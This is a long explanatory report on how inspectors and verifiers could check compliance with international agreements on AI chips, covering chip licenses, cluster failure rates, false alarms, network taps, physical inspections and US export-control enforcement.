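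A longer run would force the operator to keep checking in. With five-day licenses, a 60-day run would require at least 11 renewals after the first license. At each renewal, the chip would have to reply from the right area with the right firmware while doing forbidden work, so the operator couldn't just stop replying and would have to deceive the verifier each time.

But a license makes some false alarms harmful. If a server fault stops an honest operator's chips during a training run, the operator loses time and money. A government may also hesitate to buy chips that a rival could switch off by refusing to renew the license. Such licenses are still a proposal. NVIDIA states that its chips have no kill switches. According to CAIS Action Fund, which quotes the bill, the Chip Security Act may require location checks in the US but does not require kill switches.

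### Why a valid signature is not enough

The whole system depends on the chip's key. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access can extract attestation keys from commercial processors, so a valid signature does not prove that a device is intact. A second device with a copied key could keep replying while the original chip is in a laboratory, and a license server that checked only the signature would still renew the license.

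One response is to recognize the chip by its physical behavior instead of by keys. Tee and Happel propose such hardware fingerprints in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. The method would have to be very reliable on a large fleet. If it wrongly rejected one genuine chip in 1,000, daily checks of 100,000 chips would cause 100 false alarms a day.

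Copied keys are a smaller problem if every chip has its own key and each key takes time to copy. The operator then has to copy the keys of thousands of chips, and if it must take each chip offline to do so, the verifier may notice the absences before the copies are ready. But an operator that needs only one chip, for instance to extract an encrypted model, will cause a single short absence that looks like any other fault.

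### Using check-ins to direct inspections

Inspectors can check whether the registered chip is in its rack and undamaged, which a valid signature doesn't prove. They can also disconnect the chip without warning while a distant server continues to challenge it. If valid replies keep coming, another device holds the key. If the replies stop, another device could still hold it, since an operator that notices the disconnection could keep that device from replying.

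Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections are especially useful for following up on suspicious results. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that even an imperfect location signal can make enforcement faster and better targeted.

Check-ins can greatly reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to examine. Suppose the operator with 100,000 chips has altered 1,000 of them in the past three months, and each was offline for at least eight hours. About 13,000 other chips will have been offline that long for ordinary reasons, so about 7% of these 14,000 chips are altered. If inspectors sample only from this group and recognize every altered chip they examine, they need 41 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one, instead of 300 from the whole stock. If inspectors verify the operator's repair records and these explain 9,000 of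 the outages, 14 samples are enough.

Inspectors still have to sample some chips with perfect check-in records. An operator with copied keys could use them to answer check-ins for its altered chips, which would keep those chips out of the suspicious group.

An alarm can also bring inspectors in earlier. In the flexHEG example, the fast operator altered 4,000 chips a day and finished its run on day 65, before the scheduled visit on day 90. If the chips have to go offline for the work, the number of chips missing check-ins rises sharply on the first day. If the verifier allows one day for an explanation and inspectors need another week to arrive, they would reach the site on about day 9. Even if confirming and stopping the violation takes 30 days, the run would end on day 39, before it was complete.

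Inspectors can't visit the site of every silent chip. With a three-day grace period, the outage rates in the example would produce about 400,000 false alarms a year among 20.2 million chips. Checking them all at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector would take about 400 inspectors, while 154 could find a run of 10^25 operations by random sampling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes BIS as having a small budget and outdated technology as of July 2026. A verifier with so few resources would have to settle most alarms from records and returned parts, and visit only the most suspicious cases and a random selection of the rest.

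## Hardware failures in large training clusters: telling faults from tampering

The outage rates in the check-in example were invented, but AI companies have published failure records from real training runs. These records give a rough idea of how many anomalies unrelated to tampering a verifier would have to deal with. Companies track failures closely because the chips in a training run normally work in step, so a single fault can stop thousands of them.

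### How often chips fail

The best-known record is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 models. The largest used up to 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days the training job stopped 466 times. Engineers had planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected. That is 7.8 unexpected stops a day, or about 47 a day for a cluster of 100,000 chips. The table groups Meta's causes and adds what a verifier might notice in each case:

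| Cause | Stops in 54 days | Per day, scaled to 100,000 chips | What a verifier might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip or chip memory | 245 | 27.7 | Missed check-ins, or a different chip in the rack |
| Control processor inside the chip | 17 | 1.9 | A chip that doesn't answer until someone restarts it |
| Network cable, switch or card | 42 | 4.7 | Lost contact or slower replies |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 3.6 | Servers switched off, firmware changed |
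| Other server parts | 14 | 1.6 | Lost contact, swapped boards |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 0.7 | Results that don't match when repeated |
| Software or unknown | 63 | 7.1 | Usually nothing, because the chip still answers |

Leaving out the last row, about 40 stops a day might look suspicious. (Meta attributes 58.7% of the unexpected stops to its GPUs, but its own counts give 64%. The difference comes from an error in one percentage.)

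Newer records give rates of the same order of magnitude. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight chips, this is 29 a day for 100,000 chips. But they also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 B200s that had 17 failures in 55 days. This scales to 61 a day for 100,000 chips, although with so few failures the true rate could easily be from 36 to 98.

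A dishonest operator could exploit this uncertainty. Suppose its true failure rate is 29 servers a day, and the verifier would accept anything up to 80. The operator could take another 50 servers offline every day without exceeding that limit. With eight chips in each server, it could alter 20,000 chips in 50 days. A verifier therefore needs a separate baseline for each operator and type of chip.

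The baseline also changes over time. Faulty processors caused 35% of the unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run but only 7% in the later Meta job, where memory had become the leading cause. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes Meta's introduction of AMD's MI350X chips, whose training-failure rate has more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed new kinds of fault. A verifier that judged the new chips by the record of older ones would have found their failure rate suspiciously high. An operator could also over-report failures in the early years of an agreement so that later tampering would not stand out, so the verifier should check some reported failures even when the total looks normal.

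Interruption counts don't measure how many chips are out of service. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that servers in Delta, an American university system with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs, were available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would have about 500 unavailable at any moment. Repairs can also take chips out of the building. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If this is the share of servers that fail, 2,000 to 5,000 of the 100,000 chips would be in a failed server each month.

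### Faults that look like tampering

Lost contact is the most obvious example. In two of the 17 failures in the cluster that Lablup studied, a chip lost its internal connection to its server, and in two others, nobody could reach the server. At Delta, an error in one GPU's control processor took a server out of service for 23 hours, almost three times as long as the laboratory in the earlier example needed to alter a chip. Honest operators may be unable to explain a fault because they haven't noticed it. One memory error at Delta lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

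A repair can make attestation fail, because the chip on a replacement board signs with a different key from the one in the registry. Attestation would also fail if the operator had replaced the original chip in order to take it to a laboratory. The verifier can tell the two cases apart only if the operator hands over the old board and inspectors find the expected fault.

Firmware mismatches are also likely to be common. During the Llama 3 run, Meta's automated maintenance, which included firmware upgrades, interrupted training at least once a day. During such an upgrade, some servers have the old version and others the new one. An operator may also have to install an urgent fix before the verifier has approved it. An investigation can also change a chip's settings. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that an NVIDIA diagnostic tool removed a limit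 engineers had placed on the chips' clock speed, after which the chips unexpectedly slowed down.

No comparable figures exist for tamper sensors because no large AI cluster uses them yet, but the Llama 3 run shows what they would have to tolerate. Higher midday temperatures changed training speed by 1–2%, and the data center's power use could rise or fall by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or restarted together. An enclosure that erases its key when it senses unusual heat or voltage must ignore such changes, as well as vibration from fans or from moving a rack. If one device in 1,000 erased its key by mistake each year, an operator with 100,000 devices would lose 100 keys a year.

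In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Shavit's design relies on repeating parts of a training run and comparing the results, so corruption could make an honest transcript look fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests occasionally repeating any computation whose result differs a lot from what the operator declared. It treats hardware errors as very rare, citing studies that found up to about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. But Meta's six cases of corruption came from about 21 million chip-hours, or about 280 per billion, and they include only errors that interrupted training.

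The verifier should repeat the computation on a different chip, since a defective one may make the same mistake again. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and their investigations took from several hours to several days. Testing the suspected chip doesn't always reveal the defect. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found only 70% of such defects. Meta (2025) explains that the errors can depend on the chip's voltage, temperature and age, so a chip may pass every test for months and then fail. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues) reports that engineers often can't distinguish these hardware faults from software problems, even when fixing their own company's cluster.

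### Why most alarms would be false

At 40 anomalies a day, 100,000 chips produce about 10,000 anomalies in eight months. Suppose a verifier investigates all of them, and tampering caused only one. The verifier's test raises an alarm for 95% of tampered chips and only 1% of chips with innocent faults. It will probably catch the tampered chip, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that any particular alarm is genuine:

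P(tampering | alarm) = P(alarm | tampering) × P(tampering) / P(alarm)

= (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99% of the alarms are therefore false, even though the test is wrong about only 1% of innocent faults.

Google also encountered silent data corruption. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its software repeated about 0.25% of training steps because their results looked suspicious, but only 6% of these turned out to be genuine hardware corruption. The false alarms didn't matter much because the software only had to repeat one step each time.

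A more accurate detector would not necessarily solve the problem. The one described in *TrainSDC* (2026) raised a single false alarm in 1,628 steps and noticed about two-thirds of the errors that researchers introduced. If it monitored a run in which 0.015% of steps were corrupted, as Google's figures imply, only about 14% of its alarms would be genuine. (A single false alarm is too few to measure the rate precisely, so the real share could be much higher or lower.)

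False alarms cost far more when the response is drastic. At $2 per chip-hour, shutting down 100,000 H100s for a day would waste $4.8 million of computing. A verifier that did this for each of the 100 false alarms would waste $480 million in eight months and leave the chips idle 40% of the time.

### What changes the odds

A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first. Of the 100 innocent chips that failed the first test, only about one would fail the second. The table shows the chance that tampering is the cause if a chip fails every test, assuming each test is as good as the one above:

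| Share of anomalies caused by tampering | Fails one test | Fails two | Fails three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 90% |

The verifier can be more certain of tampering if it requires a chip to fail all three tests, but it will miss more violations. A tampered chip has a 95% chance of failing one test but only an 86% chance of failing all three.

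Repeating the same test is less useful, because a lasting defect will cause the same false alarm every time. If half of the 100 false alarms come from such defects, repetition can't raise the chance that an alarm means tampering above about 2%. How many alarms repetition clears depends on the kind of fault. Repetition cleared 94% of Google's suspicious steps, whereas in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting alone resolved 23% of failures. Passing the second test doesn't rule out tampering, since the operator may have restored the original firmware between tests. The verifier should therefore repeat the test immediately, as Google did.

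Different kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent. For a chip that has missed its check-ins, the verifier could compare the server's power record, the camera footage and the seal. Such evidence can still share an innocent cause. An overheated hall might disconnect a chip, set off its tamper sensor and make its attestation fail, and a verifier that counted these as three separate signs of tampering would be far too confident. The monitoring equipment can also break. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) lists two sources of false alarms, faults in the checking mechanism and rounding in the chip's arithmetic. Because of the rounding, engineers have to set a threshold that trades missed errors against false alarms.

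Where and when anomalies occur can also help distinguish tampering from faults, but ordinary faults cluster too. Lablup found that three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from training. Repeated trouble in one server therefore suggests bad hardware at least as much as tampering. It would be more suspicious if many servers with no history of faults were each absent once, briefly.

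Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 20 equal halls, each with about two suspicious anomalies a day. If faults were independent, some hall would have ten or more in one day only about once every three years. The verifier should investigate when this happens, but a cooling failure could easily have caused it. Delta had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years, caused by a tornado, file-system errors, network problems and maintenance. An operator can usually prove causes like these with records from outside the data center.

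The base-rate problem is also less serious for violations that need many chips. In the example, an honest operator causes about 12 false alarms a month. An operator that altered 1,000 chips in a month would cause about 950 more alarms if each altered chip produced an anomaly. The verifier wouldn't know which alarms were genuine, but it would have good reason to send inspectors. An operator that alters only one chip, to steal a model or find a software flaw, adds at most one alarm to the usual 12.

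### The attribution problem

A verifier that is fairly sure of tampering still has to convince others. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, calls this the attribution problem. An operator has less reason to fear detection if it can blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating.

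If an operator can explain away nine in ten detections, the required inspection rate in the earlier inspection game rises from 10% to at least 53%. But a verifier that treated all 40 suspicious anomalies a day as violations would, on average, accuse an honest operator within the first hour. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programs as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

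Cankaya proposes that engineers test the system before the agreement takes effect to learn what false alarms it typically produces and why. He also proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a procedure for investigating anomalies. At each step, the operator would disclose more and the verifier would investigate further, until they could attribute the anomaly to a technical error or malice. He doesn't specify the steps, but asks readers which procedure would satisfy both sides and what it could borrow from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons agreements.

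Inspectors may not always be able to tell whether a failure was a fault or tampering. ByteDance's engineers had full access to their own machines and good reason to find the cause, yet their procedure is to treat a failure as temporary and restart the job if all the tests pass. A treaty procedure would need a similar category for unexplained anomalies, with a limit on how many an operator may have.

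### Agreed steps for ambiguous findings

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes five increasingly forceful responses that could serve as such a procedure:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation. Arms-control agreements have used permanent commissions of experts from both sides for this.
2. It investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by temporarily sampling more chips there. The IAEA sometimes responds to ambiguous findings by having a facility's nuclear material counted again, which is slow and expensive. The cost gives operators a reason to avoid ambiguous findings.
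3. It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. A compliance test that usually answers only yes or no could reveal more detail, or more people could examine the operator's records. In the extreme case, the verifier could read the operator's code.
4. In an emergency, it demands that the operator turn off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. The states enforcing the agreement impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that an operator can't commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones.

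The early steps can serve as the independent tests in the earlier example. The verifier would request records for all 10,000 anomalies, examine returned parts or send inspectors in about 100 cases, and use intrusive methods in about two. This keeps costs down and protects honest operators' secrets, but only if the records check rarely flags innocent faults. If it flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, the second step would cover about 1,000 cases.

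The response should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. ByteDance's software sometimes removes eight servers from a training job when only one or two are faulty, because spare servers can replace them and a quick restart matters more than a precise diagnosis. A verifier can likewise request repair records on weak evidence. Wrongly refusing to renew an operating license does much more harm, so a single failed test shouldn't trigger an automatic refusal.

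Each step needs a deadline. In the flexHEG example, the verifier had 30 days to confirm a violation and stop a 60-day training run. If the operator could take ten days to respond at each of the first four steps, the procedure would last 40 days and the run might finish first. The operator should also have to keep failed parts and logs until the verifier closes the case, so that it can't destroy evidence while preparing its answer.

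An operator might still refuse to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that states could define refusal as a violation of the procedure and presume it indicates a more serious one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The verifier would only have to prove that the operator had missed a deadline or withheld a part it had agreed to hand over, not why the chip failed its check.

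## A 2026 design for low-trust verification: inspecting chips inside a working data center

Inspectors who follow up an alarm have to work inside a data center that the operator wants to keep running, among machines that hold some of the operator's most valuable secrets. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has designed a verification system for these conditions. The design is untested, and his 2026 working paper on it is a draft with questions for specialists throughout.

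Cankaya assumes a worst case for both sides. The operator is a government acting with all its domestic companies that wants to break an agreement in secret. The verifier is a rival government acting with its own companies that wants to steal the operator's models, code and data. The system therefore has to expose violations by the operator without helping the verifier steal.

It also has to work with existing AI chips and be ready within weeks or months. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

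### What to watch, what to sample and what never to trust

The design sorts everything in the data center into three groups:

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Watched continuously | People who enter or leave, and the devices they touch; radio signals and sound from the servers; the cabling of the verifier's equipment; the perimeter |
| Inspected occasionally, in random samples | Simple components without digital logic, such as optical splitters; the verifier's sensors; signs of who made a device; any seals |
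| Never trusted, even after inspection | Chips that the side relying on them did not make and assemble at home; software that this side neither wrote at home nor can check by mathematical proof |

The last row follows from how well someone can hide a backdoor. Cankaya cites researchers who built one by changing a chip's dopants, the impurities that give its parts their electrical properties. They added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, so the backdoor was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. By Cankaya's standard, neither the United States nor China could trust a chip made in Taiwan, however closely their inspectors examined it.

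The components in the middle row are much easier to check. A basic optical splitter is a set of glass fibers fused together so that light entering one leaves through several. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, or remove it at short notice and take it to a laboratory. Inspectors in Cankaya's design therefore mainly check that equipment is wired and installed correctly, and don't need to examine silicon in depth.

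### Recording data outside the chip

A *network tap* is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use such taps. In Cankaya's design, every connection into or out of a group of AI chips passes through a tap, which computes hashes of the data and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data itself, or the means to reproduce it.

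The verifier can later choose some of the hashes at random and ask the operator to enter the matching data into a small, isolated cluster inside the operator's data center. The cluster contains computers from the operator, the verifier and a third party. Each repeats the recorded computation and checks whether the agreement allows it, and the cluster releases a result only if all three agree. The operator fails the check if it can't produce data that matches a hash.

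An operator gains little by altering a chip's firmware or copying its signing key, because the evidence comes from the cable. To deceive the verifier, it would have to make the tap produce false hashes that hold up in later audits. If it disabled the tap, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped.

The verifier needs AI chips to repeat a large computation in a reasonable time, but it may not trust those chips either. Cankaya's solution is a simple, trusted computer that sends an AI chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed result. The simple computer then compares the chip's result with the claimed one. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it doesn't have the claimed result.

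All this depends on data having no other way in or out. An operator might send it by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks reducing such leaks to below a kilobit per second is more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text per second, so an operator could still receive answers from a forbidden model running inside.

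Training is harder to monitor than the use of finished models because a training run connects thousands of chips with very fast links, while finished models can run on groups of a few hundred. To monitor training, inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or use taps that can sample extremely fast traffic, and engineers are still testing whether such taps are practical. The verifier also can't use taps to monitor data centers it doesn't know about.

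### Guards or occasional inspections

Shavit thought occasional inspections would work because most physical attacks on a chip do damage that is nearly impossible to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart call checking for tampering "Easy if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with". Cankaya also considers seals useful, but he doubts they will be enough against a highly capable state soon, if ever. He therefore wants cameras, sensors or even guards to watch the equipment constantly.

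His reason is that a verifier doesn't know everything a rival's laboratories can do. Inspectors can't estimate how likely they are to recognize a method of tampering they have never encountered.

Guards can catch tampering without recognizing the damage to a chip. To alter 200 chips a day, an operator must take that many out of their racks or bring laboratory equipment to them, and a guard or camera can detect either. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of recognizing the operator's method, and guards have an independent 80% chance of noticing the work. The chance that at least one group discovers the tampering is 90%. Guards could also raise the alarm on the first day of tampering, without waiting for a quarterly visit.

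The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Scher and Thiergart's remark applies only to chips that are already tamper-evident, which they expect to take one to five years to develop. They also want continuous monitoring if routine visits would be too infrequent. Shavit may well be right about attacks that an operator has to repeat on thousands of chips, since each chip gives inspectors another chance to find a mistake. But a verifier can't test this in advance against methods that a rival keeps secret, so relying on inspections alone would be risky.

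Guards have weaknesses too. The operator may bribe or deceive them, and they see nothing if it attacks the chips through software or if the chips left the factory with a backdoor. They are also expensive at small sites. Suppose a data center needs five guard posts, staffed day and night. Each post takes about five people, so the site needs 25. At $200,000 per person per year, five years of guarding cost $25 million:

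| Size of site | Cost of the chips at $25,000 each | Cost of guarding for five years, relative to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | $2.5 billion | 1% |
| 10,000 H100s | $250 million | 10% |
| 1,000 H100s | $25 million | 100% |

If guarding counts toward Cankaya's cost target, only very large sites can meet the stricter 1% figure. A verifier could rely more on cameras at smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart also suggest moving AI chips into a small number of data centers, where their current owners could keep using them.

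*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further than Cankaya. It requires continuous verification at declared sites, with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. If the treaty's technical body decides this is not enough, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they stay off. The draft notes that American slaughterhouses already can't operate unless government inspectors are on site.

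### How inspections support other evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four co-authors propose six *layers* of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Inspections are not one of the six, but they support all of them:

| Layer | Source of evidence | What inspectors could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip safeguards | Signed records from the AI chips | Examine random chips for tampering, unless the chips are tamper-proof |
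| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | Examine a random sample of the taps' enclosures |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar measurements | Examine a random sample of the sensors' enclosures |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who report violations | Meet employees regularly in person |
| Interviews | Contradictions or slips in employees' answers | Conduct the interviews |
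| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Visit the sites that agencies suspect |

Baker and his co-authors describe the layers as largely independent, but the first three could share a weakness. If an operator learns to open and reclose a certain seal without leaving a mark, it can do so on chips, taps and sensors. The other three layers might then expose the tampering, because altering thousands of chips takes many technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

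The same work lists cameras and searches for hidden data centers only as supplementary measures, because a determined operator could get around them. But doing so may expose the operator in another way. For example, an operator that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work.

### Examining a server

Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips. Inspectors name their random sample by identifier only after they arrive, so the operator can't prepare those chips in advance. The IAEA used to give 24 hours' notice of an inspection, but its stronger agreements allow two hours or less. Inspectors also watch the exits so that nobody can remove or exchange chips. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* adds a rule that sites must keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them. Otherwise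 an operator could always claim that a chosen chip had left the day before.

The chosen chips are probably in use, and removing one server can stop thousands of others that work in step with it. But large training runs stop often anyway. Meta's Llama 3 run, for example, stopped about once every three hours. Inspectors could wait for the next stop and have spare servers replace the ones they want to examine. Until then, someone has to watch the chosen servers, because the operator now knows which they are.

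One of the operator's technicians then shuts down the server and pulls it out of the rack. Cutting the power erases the chips' working memory but not the storage drives, so the operator will want to keep the drives away from the inspectors.

The inspectors read the serial numbers and compare the seals and circuit boards with photographs from an earlier visit. They look for added parts, fresh solder and scratches. In a liquid-cooled server, a metal plate covers each chip. A technician has to remove the plate before inspectors can see the chip's packaging, then refit it and check for leaks. Seals fitted over the plates' screws at the factory would avoid much of this work. Inspectors would still have to open some servers, since an attacker might reach a chip from the other side of the board.

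X-rays can reveal some hidden wires or components without opening the package. To see the circuits in detail, a laboratory has to remove the chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and his co-authors suggest speeding this up by grinding each of many copies of a chip down to a different layer. This could reveal a backdoor present throughout a production run, but it would not reliably reveal an alteration made later to a single chip, because the other copies would lack it.

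The operator may prefer to send chips to a neutral site for the more detailed checks. The chips would have to travel in a sealed container, accompanied by representatives of both sides, and the operator would need replacement chips until the originals came back.

When a server returns to its rack, the inspectors attach new seals, take new photographs and update the registry. They may also want to check that no forbidden program or data remains on it. In Cankaya's method, the verifier fills all the memory and storage with random data, then demands randomly chosen pieces of it back within a time limit. If the operator has kept something hidden on the server, there isn't enough room for all the random data, and some answers will be missing or late. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole group of chips takes tens of minutes, and filling the drives takes hours.

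### Downtime and inspectors

In his 2023 comparison with nuclear arms control, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, which is enough to cover a liquid-cooled rack of 72. If a violation requires 10,000 chips for a year, inspectors must examine 0.023% of all chips each year to have a 90% chance of detecting it, and the interruptions reduce the chips' output by 0.006%. To be cautious, Baker treated AI chips as if they produced the whole world's economic output. He estimated that nuclear inspections cost 0.002% of world economic output, assuming that each plant loses two days of production a year. He warns that these calculations are extremely rough.

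Under the same assumption, inspectors of the chips in use in 2026 would need about 154,000 samples a year to detect a run of 10^25 operations, according to Shavit's formula. If each sample interrupts 100 chip-days of work, the interruptions would take up about 0.2% of the world's AI computing and cost around $740 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Detecting a run of 10^26 operations would cost a tenth as much. Ordinary faults can cause more downtime than these inspections would. Servers in the Delta system were unavailable 0.5% of the time.

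The allowance of 100 chip-days is too low if each examination interrupts a large training run. Stopping 16,384 chips for half an hour wastes about 341 chip-days. Inspectors can avoid most of this loss by waiting for stops that would happen anyway and examining many servers during each one.

Baker also estimated the inspectors' workload if the world had 2.5 billion AI chips, over 100 times as many as in 2026. They would have to examine 58,000 chips a year if a violation required 100,000 chips, or 580,000 if it required only 10,000. He estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year when they check the inventories of nuclear facilities. A large nuclear facility can take ten inspectors one to two weeks. In that time, ten inspectors working at Shavit's rate of four chips each per day would examine 280 to 560 chips.

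An inspectorate for data centers could be similar in size to existing inspectorates. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament, reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 people enforcing the chemical weapons treaty. With 3,000 visits a year, inspectors could visit 250 data centers once a month or 125 twice a month. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide in 2023, many of which presumably had no advanced AI chips.

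These figures apply to occasional visits. Guarding 250 data centers with 25 people each would take 6,250 people, more than 20 times the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

### Managed access

*Managed access* is an arrangement that lets inspectors answer an agreed question while limiting what else they can see or touch. Without it, operators may oppose inspections altogether. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets.

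Nuclear inspectors have worked under such restrictions for decades. Baker describes several of them:

- Officials of the inspected country examine the inspectors' equipment when it arrives.
- Escorts stay with the inspectors throughout the visit.
- People who monitor a site's perimeter may not enter the site.
- Video cameras do not transmit live pictures to the outside.
- During inspections under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, the host put soft covers over the warheads on a missile. Inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

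In a data center, the operator could similarly cover neighboring racks, switch off screens and hide customers' names. According to an IAEA report that Baker quotes, there had been no substantiated leak since 1970 of the information its inspectors collect.

An inspector who handles a server could also sabotage it or attach a listening device, so the operator may prefer to have its own technicians do all the work while the inspectors watch. If the operator refused to take back any of the examined chips, replacing them would cost over five times as much as the downtime.

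The verifier's permanent equipment creates a similar risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides agree on simple designs, and that the operator scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The verifier then has to make sure the operator hasn't altered the devices. It can use tamper-evident cameras and enclosures and examine them during its visits.

Cankaya worries most about leaks from the isolated cluster that carries out the audits, because the verifier's computers there process the operator's models and customer data. Both sides receive an identical copy of everything that leaves the cluster, so the operator can check that it contains only the agreed result. A computer rigged to leak data could still send a one-bit message by causing a fault. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to investigate once the number of faults reaches a set limit. If the limit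 is too low, ordinary hardware failures will also trigger investigations.

Inspectors may be spies. Cankaya suggests that operators require inspection teams made up of people from different backgrounds, who watch each other. Operators may find an international body easier to trust than a rival government, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that such a body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state.

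Some sites may be too secret for ordinary inspections. The 2025 draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities. This would make an agreement easier for military operators to accept, but it would also give a state a reason to do forbidden work in a facility it could call sensitive, so the automated checks there would have to be especially reliable.

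### The need for a trial

Ansari considers physical inspections of data centers possible with existing methods, although they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also cites a framework for auditing AI companies whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. The framework's developers say that level is not yet feasible.

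*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, estimates that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. It describes a scheme with special verification hardware in the data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a similar basic design with added devices and an isolated cluster. His working paper leaves open how to install the taps securely and power them.

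*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes trial inspections, limited to the largest clusters and designed to protect trade secrets. As of December 2026, no one appears to have run a public trial of searching a working AI data center for altered chips. A trial could measure the downtime and the number of false alarms, which are assumptions in the estimates above.

It could also measure inspection sensitivity. A team of friendly attackers would secretly alter some chips, and inspectors would try to find them. If the inspectors examined 30 altered chips and recognized every one, the verifier could be 95% confident that they would recognize at least 90% of chips altered in the same ways. The result would not apply to methods the team didn't know about, so Cankaya's reason for wanting guards would remain.

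## US export controls on AI chips: audits, the Chip Security Act and penalties

American officials already inspect AI chips abroad, and people who deceive them can go to prison. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its inspectors check that chips sold to other countries have stayed there. They look for missing chips, not tampering, but their checks still give some idea of what inspectors would face under an agreement on AI, because the buyers control the chips and can make a lot of money by deceiving the inspectors.

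### End-use checks and the scale of smuggling

In an *end-use check*, an officer from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, visits a foreign buyer to see whether exported goods are at the location given in the paperwork. BIS also uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, and reports from companies that have discovered their own violations. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that these methods could never stop all smuggling. The aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings so that fewer chips go missing.

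BIS does this work on a small budget. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, BIS received a 23% budget increase for fiscal year 2026, including money earmarked for enforcing semiconductor rules. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends stationing more investigators in trading hubs such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates.

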